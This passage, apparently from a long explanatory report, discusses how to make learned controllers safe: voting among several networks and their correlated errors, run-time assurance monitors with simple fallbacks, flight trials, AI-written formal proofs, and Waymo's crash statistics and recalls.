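The paper does not state which network the attacks targeted, so its results do not show how well an attack on one network works on the others. Such attacks often transfer. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked an online digit classifier without access to its weights. They sent it images, trained their own network on the labels it returned, and designed adversarial images against that substitute. The online classifier misclassified 84% of them. An attacker who can obtain all three networks in a voting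 system can also search directly for an image that all three misclassify. Networks that fail independently on ordinary inputs may therefore fail together under attack.

### Voting on each pixel

A self-driving train has to find its own track in the camera image before it can look for obstacles on that track. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a system in which three networks each classify every pixel as track or background, and a majority vote sets each pixel's label. The networks have different architectures but receive the same camera images and were trained on the same data.

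The study scores a result by dividing the area that the predicted and true tracks share by the total area they cover. Across 2,328 test images, the vote scored higher than all three networks 32% of the time, higher than at least two of them almost 85% of the time, and lower than all three on only 13 images. Pixel voting works well when the networks make mistakes in different places. In one image, all three wrongly marked extra track to the left, but in different positions, so the vote removed it.

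The study also tested a rule that used the output of the most confident network. In a dark tunnel, this rule selected a network that had found no track and had a confidence of 100%, although the other two had found parts of it.

The test images came from the same Norwegian railway line as many of the training images, and most showed simple scenes. The study did not compare the networks' failures with what would be expected if they failed independently.

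### Reloading damaged networks

Some failures begin after installation, for example when radiation changes a stored weight or an attacker tampers with the memory. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested a remedy in which the system regularly reloads one of its networks from a safe copy.

The researchers simulated a car with three object detectors on eight routes, with five runs of about 30 seconds on each. Injected faults damaged the networks after eight seconds on average, and later stopped them altogether. Without periodic renewal, the car collided in 33 of 40 runs. When the system renewed a network every three seconds, the car had no collisions in 40 runs. On one route they also tried longer intervals. The car collided in one of five runs at five seconds, two of five at seven seconds and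 three of five at nine seconds.

Forty runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 7% per run, with 95% confidence, under these artificially frequent faults. The study assumes that the voter and the renewal mechanism never fail, and it does not compare the driving failures with those expected if the models failed independently.

Renewal cannot correct what a network learned wrongly. The safe copy contains the same weights, so the reloaded network will miss any pedestrian the original missed. The experiment is evidence about damage and tampering, which resemble the random faults of older engineering, but not about systematic errors.

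### Measuring shared errors

Researchers often describe shared errors by a correlation ρ, which is 0 if two versions fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If each version fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

This formula limits how much voting can reduce failures. A two-out-of-three vote fails whenever the first two versions are both wrong, whatever the third does, so its failure probability is at least ρp. If ρ is 0.37, voting can reduce failures by at most a factor of 2.7. Making the versions more accurate does not raise this limit unless their errors also become less correlated. If each version fails once in 1,000 inputs, two versions with this correlation fail together about 370 times as often as two independent ones.

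Machida's counts give correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 for the three neural networks that read digits, and 0.40 to 0.56 for the three different algorithms. In their paper on renewal, Wen and colleagues compared pairs of networks by the fraction of the less accurate network's errors that the other shared. For three networks that classify German traffic signs, this fraction averaged 44%, compared with about 5% if the errors were independent.

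The most recent measurements are of language models that judge which of two answers is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two judges that differed only in their random seed and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average correlation between different models in the group was 0.24, so changing only the seed produced less variety than changing the model.

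Better judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 98%.

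These figures don't apply directly to controllers, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using them for very different models or tasks. The judges' task is partly a matter of opinion. If the reference answer is wrong, all good judges appear to make an error together, which can raise the measured correlation considerably when real errors are rare. Language models also learn from huge, overlapping collections of text, while the designer of a small controller knows exactly what data it was trained on. The more general finding that versions trained in similar ways fail on similar inputs still seems to apply, since much smaller digit classifiers had correlations of about the same size.

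For some controllers, developers can measure the correlation. For example, they could train several VerticalCAS networks with different seeds and compare each with the table at every grid point. They would still have to weight the points by how often aircraft encounter them, and the points where a wrong advisory leads to a collision matter most.

### When several actions are safe

A digit has one correct label, but a car can often avoid an obstacle in several ways. Suppose a crate has fallen onto the road, and the car has room to stop or to move into either neighbouring lane. Three versions of the controller each propose a safe manoeuvre.

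| Source of the command | Steering | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10° left | None |
| Version B | Straight | Full |
| Version C | 10° right | None |
| Average of the three | Straight | One third |
| Middle value of each | Straight | None |

The average sends the car towards the crate with too little braking. The middle values send it there with no braking, although every version had chosen a safe action.

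Taking the middle value, known as mid-value selection, is a sensible method for redundant sensors. If two of three altimeters are accurate, the middle reading either comes from one of them or lies between them, so a single wild reading can do little harm, whereas it could badly distort an average. For commands, the method is reliable only if the safe values form one unbroken range. It suits the robot that drives towards a wall, because every speed between zero and its distance from the wall is acceptable. It can fail when a robot steers round a crate, because the unsafe angles lie between the safe ones.

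Another method is to require agreement within a threshold. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier simulation by Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, two detectors agree if they give an object the same label and their boxes around it overlap by more than 80%, again measured as the shared area divided by the total area. For a nearby car 100 pixels wide, the two boxes can be up to 11 pixels apart sideways and still agree. For a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide, two pixels is too much, so the detectors will disagree more often about small objects. A looser threshold avoids this but may treat two people standing side by side as one.

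Thresholds can also make agreement ambiguous. If three versions steer by 0, 2 and 4 degrees and the tolerance is 3 degrees, the middle version agrees with both others, but they do not agree with each other. When the versions choose among separate advisories, the result can depend on how the advisories are grouped. Two VerticalCAS networks might advise climbing at 1,500 and 2,500 feet per minute while a third advises a descent. No advisory has a majority, but a vote on direction alone would choose a climb.

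In a closed loop, the majority can also change over time. The vote may follow versions A and B, then B and C, then A and C, producing a sequence of actions that no version would have chosen alone. Engineers who have proved each version safe must therefore still prove that the voted system is safe.

### Voting on whether an action is safe

Developers can avoid some of these problems by having the versions classify a proposed action as safe or unsafe instead of choosing one themselves. A planner proposes a manoeuvre, and the car carries it out if enough versions classify it as safe. Otherwise, the planner proposes the next one. For the crate, all three versions could classify a move to the left as safe, even if two of them would have chosen something else.

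The vote is simple because the answers are only yes or no. Developers can also choose how cautious the system should be. If one vote against a manoeuvre is enough to stop it, a dangerous manoeuvre gets through only when every version fails to detect the danger, but the system also rejects more safe manoeuvres.

Machida's test on Belgian traffic signs shows how much the voting rule can matter. The best of the three models missed three of the 45 stop signs. A majority vote would have missed six, because at least two models missed each of those signs. A car that stops whenever any model reports a stop sign would have missed only the one sign that all three models missed. The sample is small, and the published results do not report how many other signs such a car would have mistaken for stop signs.

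### A voter with a proof

The voter can also fail, and having several versions does not protect against a fault in it. In *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, AP, Babu and John (2025) used the proof assistant Rocq to build a voter and prove that it meets 16 requirements. The voter chooses among sensors that measure the same quantity, such as altitude or rate of turn, and passes the chosen reading to a controller.

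A healthy sensor may differ from the true value by up to δ, so two healthy sensors can differ by up to 2δ. Let f be the largest number of sensors that can be wrong at once without reporting a fault. The voter marks a sensor as faulty if it differs by more than 2δ from at least f + 1 others, because at least one of those others must be healthy. If 2f + 1 sensors report no fault, the rules can classify every one of them.

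Suppose three altimeters are each accurate to within 10 feet when working, and at most one can be faulty. They read 1,000, 1,012 and 1,060 feet. The third reading differs from both others by more than 20 feet, so the voter rejects it.

The proof guarantees that a reading the voter accepts is within 3δ (30 feet in this example) of the true value. No voter that only compares readings can always do better. If one sensor reads x + 3δ and the others read x + δ, the true value could be x, which makes the first sensor wrong, or x + 2δ, which makes it healthy, and the voter cannot tell which from the readings alone.

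This voter stays with one sensor as long as possible to avoid unnecessary switching, unlike mid-value selection. If that sensor gives a bad reading, the voter repeats the last good one and reports how old it is. After m bad cycles in a row, it permanently excludes the sensor and switches to a healthy one. If it cannot identify a healthy sensor, it reports this and keeps the old reading for a while. The reading is never more than 2(m − 1) cycles old while enough sensors remain in use.

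All these guarantees assume that no more than a stated number of sensors fail at once. Using the same voter for the outputs of three networks would require a limit on how often they share errors, and the experiments cast doubt on such a limit. If two networks make the same mistake, the voter will reject the third network's correct output, and if the mistake lasts for m cycles, it will exclude that network permanently. Permanent exclusion suits a broken sensor, but a network that fails on one difficult scene may be right on the next.

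### When no majority exists

If three versions give three different answers to a question with one right answer, at least two of them are wrong. The disagreement is a sign that the scene is difficult, but it does not show which versions are wrong. Disagreement about which manoeuvre to make is even less informative, since all three manoeuvres may be safe.

Machida recommends using several models mainly to detect errors. Suppose the system in the digit test used the neural network's answer and raised an alarm whenever either of the other models disagreed. It would catch at least 43 of the network's 109 errors. All three models were wrong on the other 66 digits, so the alarm would catch those errors only where another model gave a different wrong answer. It would also raise 330 false alarms in 10,000 images, or about one every three seconds at ten images a second.

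The railway system treats agreement as a matter of degree. It multiplies the confidence of the combined result by the average overlap between the networks' predicted tracks, and the train slows down or stops if the product is below 0.56. Because the researchers chose this threshold using the test images, how well it would work on other lines is uncertain.

In Wen and colleagues' simulations, the car keeps its speed and steering when the detectors cannot agree. This does little harm for a single image, but at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in each second of disagreement. In their mathematical model, two networks that withhold their output when they disagree score higher than three that vote. However, a withheld output is not a failure in the model, even though a car that keeps driving without a new output may still crash.

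The value of the alarm therefore depends on whether the machine can safely stop, as it does with separately written programs. If a collision avoidance system stops giving advice seconds before a collision, the pilot has to decide without help.

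## Trials of a simple monitor with a safe fallback

When voting controllers disagree, the machine may have no command to follow. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, avoids this by using two controllers with different roles. A complex controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network, steers the machine most of the time. When the machine nears a safety limit, a monitor switches control to a much simpler fallback controller. The fallback can be slow and inefficient, as long as engineers can prove that it prevents accidents.

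Aerospace engineers call the use of a simple monitor with a safe fallback run-time assurance. The Boeing 777 has a version without any learned parts. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the 777's main flight controller runs alongside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that design.

### When to switch

The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still prevent an accident. Engineers first work out the recovery region, which is the set of all states from which the fallback could keep the machine safe from then on. The monitor then repeats these steps many times a second:

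1. It measures the current state.
2. It calculates every state the machine could reach before the fallback can take effect, whatever the learned controller does in the meantime.
3. If all these states are in the recovery region, the learned controller stays in charge until the next check.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

Suppose a car follows a truck, and both are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The fallback brakes at 6 m/s² until the car stops. The truck may brake at up to 8 m/s² at any moment, and the learned controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to act, so the reaction time is 0.5 seconds. The learned controller may stay in charge if the gap is larger than

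vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the car and the truck, ρ is the reaction time, a is the car's maximum acceleration, and b and B are the braking rates of the car and the truck. Engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published the same rule in 2017 in a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety.

In the worst case, the car travels 15.25 metres during the reaction time, reaches 31 metres per second and needs another 80.1 metres to stop. The truck stops in 56.25 metres, so the gap must be more than 39.1 metres. If the gap is 45 metres and the learned controller starts to accelerate as hard as it can, the fallback takes control half a second later.

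The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 39 m |
| The car travels at 32 m/s | 51 m |
| The reaction time is 1 second | 60 m |
| The car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 79 m |
| The truck never brakes harder than 6 m/s² | 20 m |
| The truck is stationary | 95 m |

Many machines have no such formula. Zheng and colleagues describe monitors that instead calculate the machine's reachable set during operation. This works only if the calculation finishes before the next check.

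### Trials in the air

Since November 2014, the F-16 fighter has had an automatic ground collision avoidance system that supervises its human pilot. According to Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, the system predicts the aircraft's possible escape paths and the future threat, decides whether to evade, and notifies the pilot. It evades by rolling the wings level and pulling up. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that the system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019.

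These rescues are good evidence that a simple monitor can correct a complex controller, although the system contains no machine learning. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that the system acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, so that it rarely disturbs a mission.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual handover on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their software constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn at that moment, and finds the smallest safety margin h along the predicted path. The aircraft then receives the command

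(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. When no margin is left, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. The number β sets how early the fallback begins to act.

The team completed 14 tests in five flights, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between the set altitudes of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and never crossed the boundary of the forbidden airspace. But it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The software also intervened higher above the altitude floor than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

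Because the pilot provoked the interventions, the tests do not show how often the software would intervene needlessly in ordinary flying. Even if the 14 tests had been a random sample of dangerous situations, 14 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 19%.

Boeing has flown a learned controller that needs such a monitor. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, trained a network with two layers of 256 units to plan a route around another aircraft. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close. The researchers concluded that the network should not fly without a safety layer. They demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan in 2021.

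*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents the monitor that Collins Aerospace built for this kind of planner. The monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft under the network's plan and a backup planner's plan, checks whether the aircraft stay far enough apart, and selects a plan. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network and a moving storm. Cofer gives no figures for interventions or remaining violations, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliably. The slides also report that a verifier found that Boeing's network fails to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

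*Aero-VPA* (2026) added a set of safety rules to a learned drone controller and tested it, apparently in simulation. On one mission, the controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the rules and 20 of 36 with them. In a larger test with the rules, it completed 94 of 180 missions. The rules intervened 6.7 times per mission on average, and one of them, a barrier, was active for about 13 seconds per mission. The improvement is large, but nearly half the missions still failed. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, so their number is not a count of accidents prevented.

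A monitor also protects only against the dangers it checks for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands about where to go and found that monitoring its low-level driving was not enough. For example, a car can keep a safe distance from the truck ahead while following it into a restricted zone. The study also tested a learned highway controller, but in only 36 runs per method.

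### What engineers have to prove

The car-following rule assumes only that the learned controller never accelerates the car at more than 2 m/s², and a few lines of code can enforce that limit. The safety proof doesn't depend on the size of the network, but engineers still have to prove that the fallback keeps the car safe from every state in the recovery region, that the monitor's prediction leaves nothing out, and that the switch works in time.

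Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging the Gap* that neural network controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria. They use run-time assurance as part of an argument for certifying such a controller.

Run-time assurance also makes it easier to update the network. Retraining undermines the evidence from earlier road tests, but a proof about the monitor and fallback remains valid. The design in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to retrain the network during operation and later return control to it. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over.

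Even the fallback does not always need to be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with a check during operation. The system keeps a complete escape plan that has already passed the check. Before the machine carries out a new command, the system checks whether the machine would still have a safe escape plan afterwards. If so, the system stores the new plan and the machine carries out the command. Otherwise, the machine follows the old plan. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

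### Checking a learned certificate during operation

When a barrier certificate is a trained network, proving it for every state in advance can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check it only in the region the machine is about to enter. With six variables and 100 grid points for each, checking every state involves a trillion points, whereas checking a single path involves only about 100.

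Their monitor observes the machine every ε seconds. It calculates a region that contains every state the machine could reach within 2ε + h seconds, where h is the time the fallback needs. A verifier then checks the certificate throughout that region. If ε is 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 3 seconds to stop the machine, the region covers the next 3.2 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds allow time for the current check and the next one to finish.

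The monitor works without access to the controller's weights. It is sound if the calculated region contains every possible state, the verifier is correct, and every check takes less than ε seconds. Henzinger and colleagues report that it detected violations with little extra computation in a satellite rendezvous task. A certificate that nobody has proved in advance may turn out to be wrong during a manoeuvre, so the machine needs a fallback that works at that point.

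### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

A monitor and a fallback are usually ordinary programs, and proving such programs correct is becoming much less laborious. The standard example of how laborious it used to be is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

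Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

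There is too much proof for anyone to read, but people don't need to read it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if an AI model sometimes writes nonsense.

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, but the proofs for the libraries don't show that a program's answers are correct. They cover 239 test programs, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes them as showing that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes.

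Other work is closer to what a monitor needs. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write three robot controllers, including a safety governor that can override the operator of an underwater vehicle to avoid a collision. The governor has 51 requirements and 613 lines of code. Whenever a verifier found an error, the language model received the result and tried again. All 15 runs with this feedback produced verified code, while none of 30 single attempts without it did. The verifiers checked models that another program had extracted from the code, so an extraction error could still invalidate the result. Verifying the compiled program avoids this risk. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof, made with AI models and expert guidance, that covers a program's whole run on a common type of PC processor.

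These methods do not prove that a network is safe. Claude could prove that the VerticalCAS program never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly, but the program would still advise a climb into another aircraft if its weights produced that advice. For a camera network, we lack a specification of what counts as a pedestrian. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that even for ordinary software, writing the specification and the model has become the bottleneck now that proofs take less work.

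### A monitor that sees through the same camera

If the car's camera network does not detect the truck, a monitor that relies on the same network calculates that the road is clear. The car-following proof is still correct, but its input is wrong. The flight trials avoided most of this problem because an F-16 measures its own altitude and position with instruments. Osipychev and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of the other aircraft's position.

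A network's own confidence is not a sufficient check. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) points out that this confidence shares the network's blind spots and can be high in conditions the network was not trained on. The paper also cites evidence that uncertainty estimates get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when they matter most to the monitor.

The monitor can have its own sensor instead. A radar can measure the distance to a truck without recognising it as a truck, so a simple program is enough. If the radar may overestimate the gap by up to 5 metres, engineers can add 5 metres to the required distance. But the camera and the radar may both miss something in heavy rain, so engineers have to measure how often they fail together, as they do with programs that vote.

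For other dangers, a simple monitor may not exist. Recognising a red light or a child about to step into the road requires much the same perception as driving. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), which pairs a camera-based neural network for taxiing aircraft with several different monitors, raises the question of whether a monitor can be simpler than the network it checks. If the monitor needs a network of its own, developers have to show that this second network is reliable enough, which is the same problem they had with the first.

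### The cost of switching early

A gap of 39 metres at 108 km/h is 1.3 seconds of driving. In dense traffic, other drivers will often move into it. If a car pulls in 25 metres ahead at the same speed, the gap is immediately too small, although nobody has done anything very dangerous. Full braking would be unnecessary and might cause a rear-end collision.

Designers could assume that vehicles ahead never brake harder than 6 m/s², which reduces the required gap to 20 metres. The monitor would then intervene much less often, but its guarantee would fail whenever a vehicle ahead braked harder. Designers could also let the car brake gently until the gap is large enough again and accept that it has no guarantee in the meantime.

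Too many false interventions can cancel out a monitor's benefit. Suppose a learned controller alone would cause one crash every 100,000 kilometres, and a monitor prevents them all. If one in 1,000 needless emergency stops leads to a rear-end collision, a monitor that brakes needlessly once every 100 kilometres causes as many crashes as it prevents. Trials therefore need to report false interventions as well as violations.

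### When stopping is not safe

Run-time assurance works best when the machine can quickly reach a state in which it is safe to do nothing, as a factory robot can by stopping. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and near an airport even its usual escape manoeuvres may be unsuitable. The F-16's ground collision system does not activate during landings, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes, since a landing aircraft has to approach the ground. TCAS II stops issuing climb and descent commands below about 1,000 feet. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports that test flights with an autonomous Cessna Caravan in California confirmed that ACAS X also behaves differently near airports than en route.

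On approach, the natural fallback is to abandon the landing and climb away. This gains time, but the aircraft still has to land before it runs out of fuel. If the learned controller is needed to find the runway in fog, a fallback that cannot find it has to fly the aircraft to another airport with better weather or conventional landing equipment. Engineers therefore have to treat an aircraft without enough fuel for that flight as outside the recovery region, even if it is flying high.

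A car on a freeway can stop, but stopping in its lane may cause a collision from behind. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop, which may be further than they can see round a bend. Pulling over onto the hard shoulder would be safer. Braking gently from the same speed, at 2 m/s², the car needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop, while it follows its lane, finds a gap in the traffic and checks that the shoulder is empty. A fallback that can do all this needs cameras or other sensors that work when the main system has failed, and it is no longer a simple program that engineers can easily prove safe.

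## The record of driverless cars on public roads

The record of driverless taxis is the largest body of observations of learned controllers in use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Their software combines neural networks with other code, and public documents rarely identify which part caused an error, so the record is stronger evidence about complete cars than about the networks inside them.

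### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes that injured someone if they had driven the same distance as its cars in the same places. Its cars had 183, or 82% fewer.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
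| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The total depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for less than a third of the miles but more than half of the crashes that human drivers would be expected to have. Without San Francisco, the reduction is about 73%.

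Waymo's cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, against an expected 58. Even allowing for chance in so small a count, the reduction is at least about 85%.

The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected of human drivers. They had two injury crashes that involved no other road user, compared with 72, and injured pedestrians in seven crashes, compared with 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. In many of these, another driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo, which the car can do little to prevent. Unnecessary braking by the Waymo may also have contributed, but the published counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they can't be used to tell whether it did.

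### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

It then counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A crash that involves a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo, so the rate per driver is the right one to compare with Waymo's. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look much worse.

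The next step adjusts for location, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city. If wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in area i, and hᵢ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

Σ wᵢ × hᵢ

For example, suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do half their driving in each. Their average is 5. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, the human benchmark for it is 6.8.

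Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that human drivers never report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. But crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%, and Waymo does not correct that figure for unreported crashes. The drop in airbag crashes also cannot be due to Waymos sometimes travelling with nobody inside to injure, because their airbags inflate even when the car is empty.

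The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and it covers all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones and those in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little, since Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

Waymo's own researchers did the main analysis and have published their method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The company releases its mileage and a list of its crashes so that others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, made a separate comparison. The institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human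 drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two studies cover different distances, so their percentages need not match, but both find a large advantage for Waymo.

The average also combines many versions of the software. Waymo argues that studies of other safety technology do the same and that splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring what the cars have done so far, but it gives no guarantee about how the next version will perform.

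### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have caused about three deaths at the national rate. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Showing that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a single death.

Waymo does not report deaths separately. Any deaths in its count are among the three crashes with serious injuries or worse, so the data are consistent with a death rate anywhere from zero to roughly the national rate. The large fall in serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, unless Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly.

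Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers caused all of these crashes, so the set contains no situation in which only a computer would make a mistake.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and counts only collisions, so it does not include the errors that led California to bar the company's cars from freeways in November 2026.

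NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own account of 13 cases in which its cars drove into construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

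Waymo stopped its driverless freeway service and recalled 3,871 cars. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update. The update was meant to make the cars recognise construction zones better, give those zones higher priority, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The errors recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, holding back all the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

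On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the corrections Waymo made after May (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The cars may return once Waymo shows that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

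A second freeway recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recall lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. By the end of November, Waymo's only fix was to keep the cars off freeways.

### Stopped school buses

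American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after the media reported that a Waymo had come out of a side street and driven past such a bus. The regulator learned of the case this way because companies only have to report crashes.

Waymo traced the fault to a conflict between two features. The older one, which is meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, had not caused this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After the update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on while the bus's lights were still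 flashing.

All 3,067 driverless cars had the fault. The first known case occurred on 22 September, about a week after the release became widespread, and police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. There were no collisions. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

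### Floods, hand signals and dark traffic lights

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. Waymo then narrowed its cars' operational design domain to exclude fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

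Another recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's signal before its view of the officer was blocked. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November 2026.

Driverless cars sometimes cause trouble by stopping. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymos stopped at intersections and held up traffic. According to Waymo, the cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. This was a common-cause failure, because the power cut made the cars need help from the same staff at the same time.

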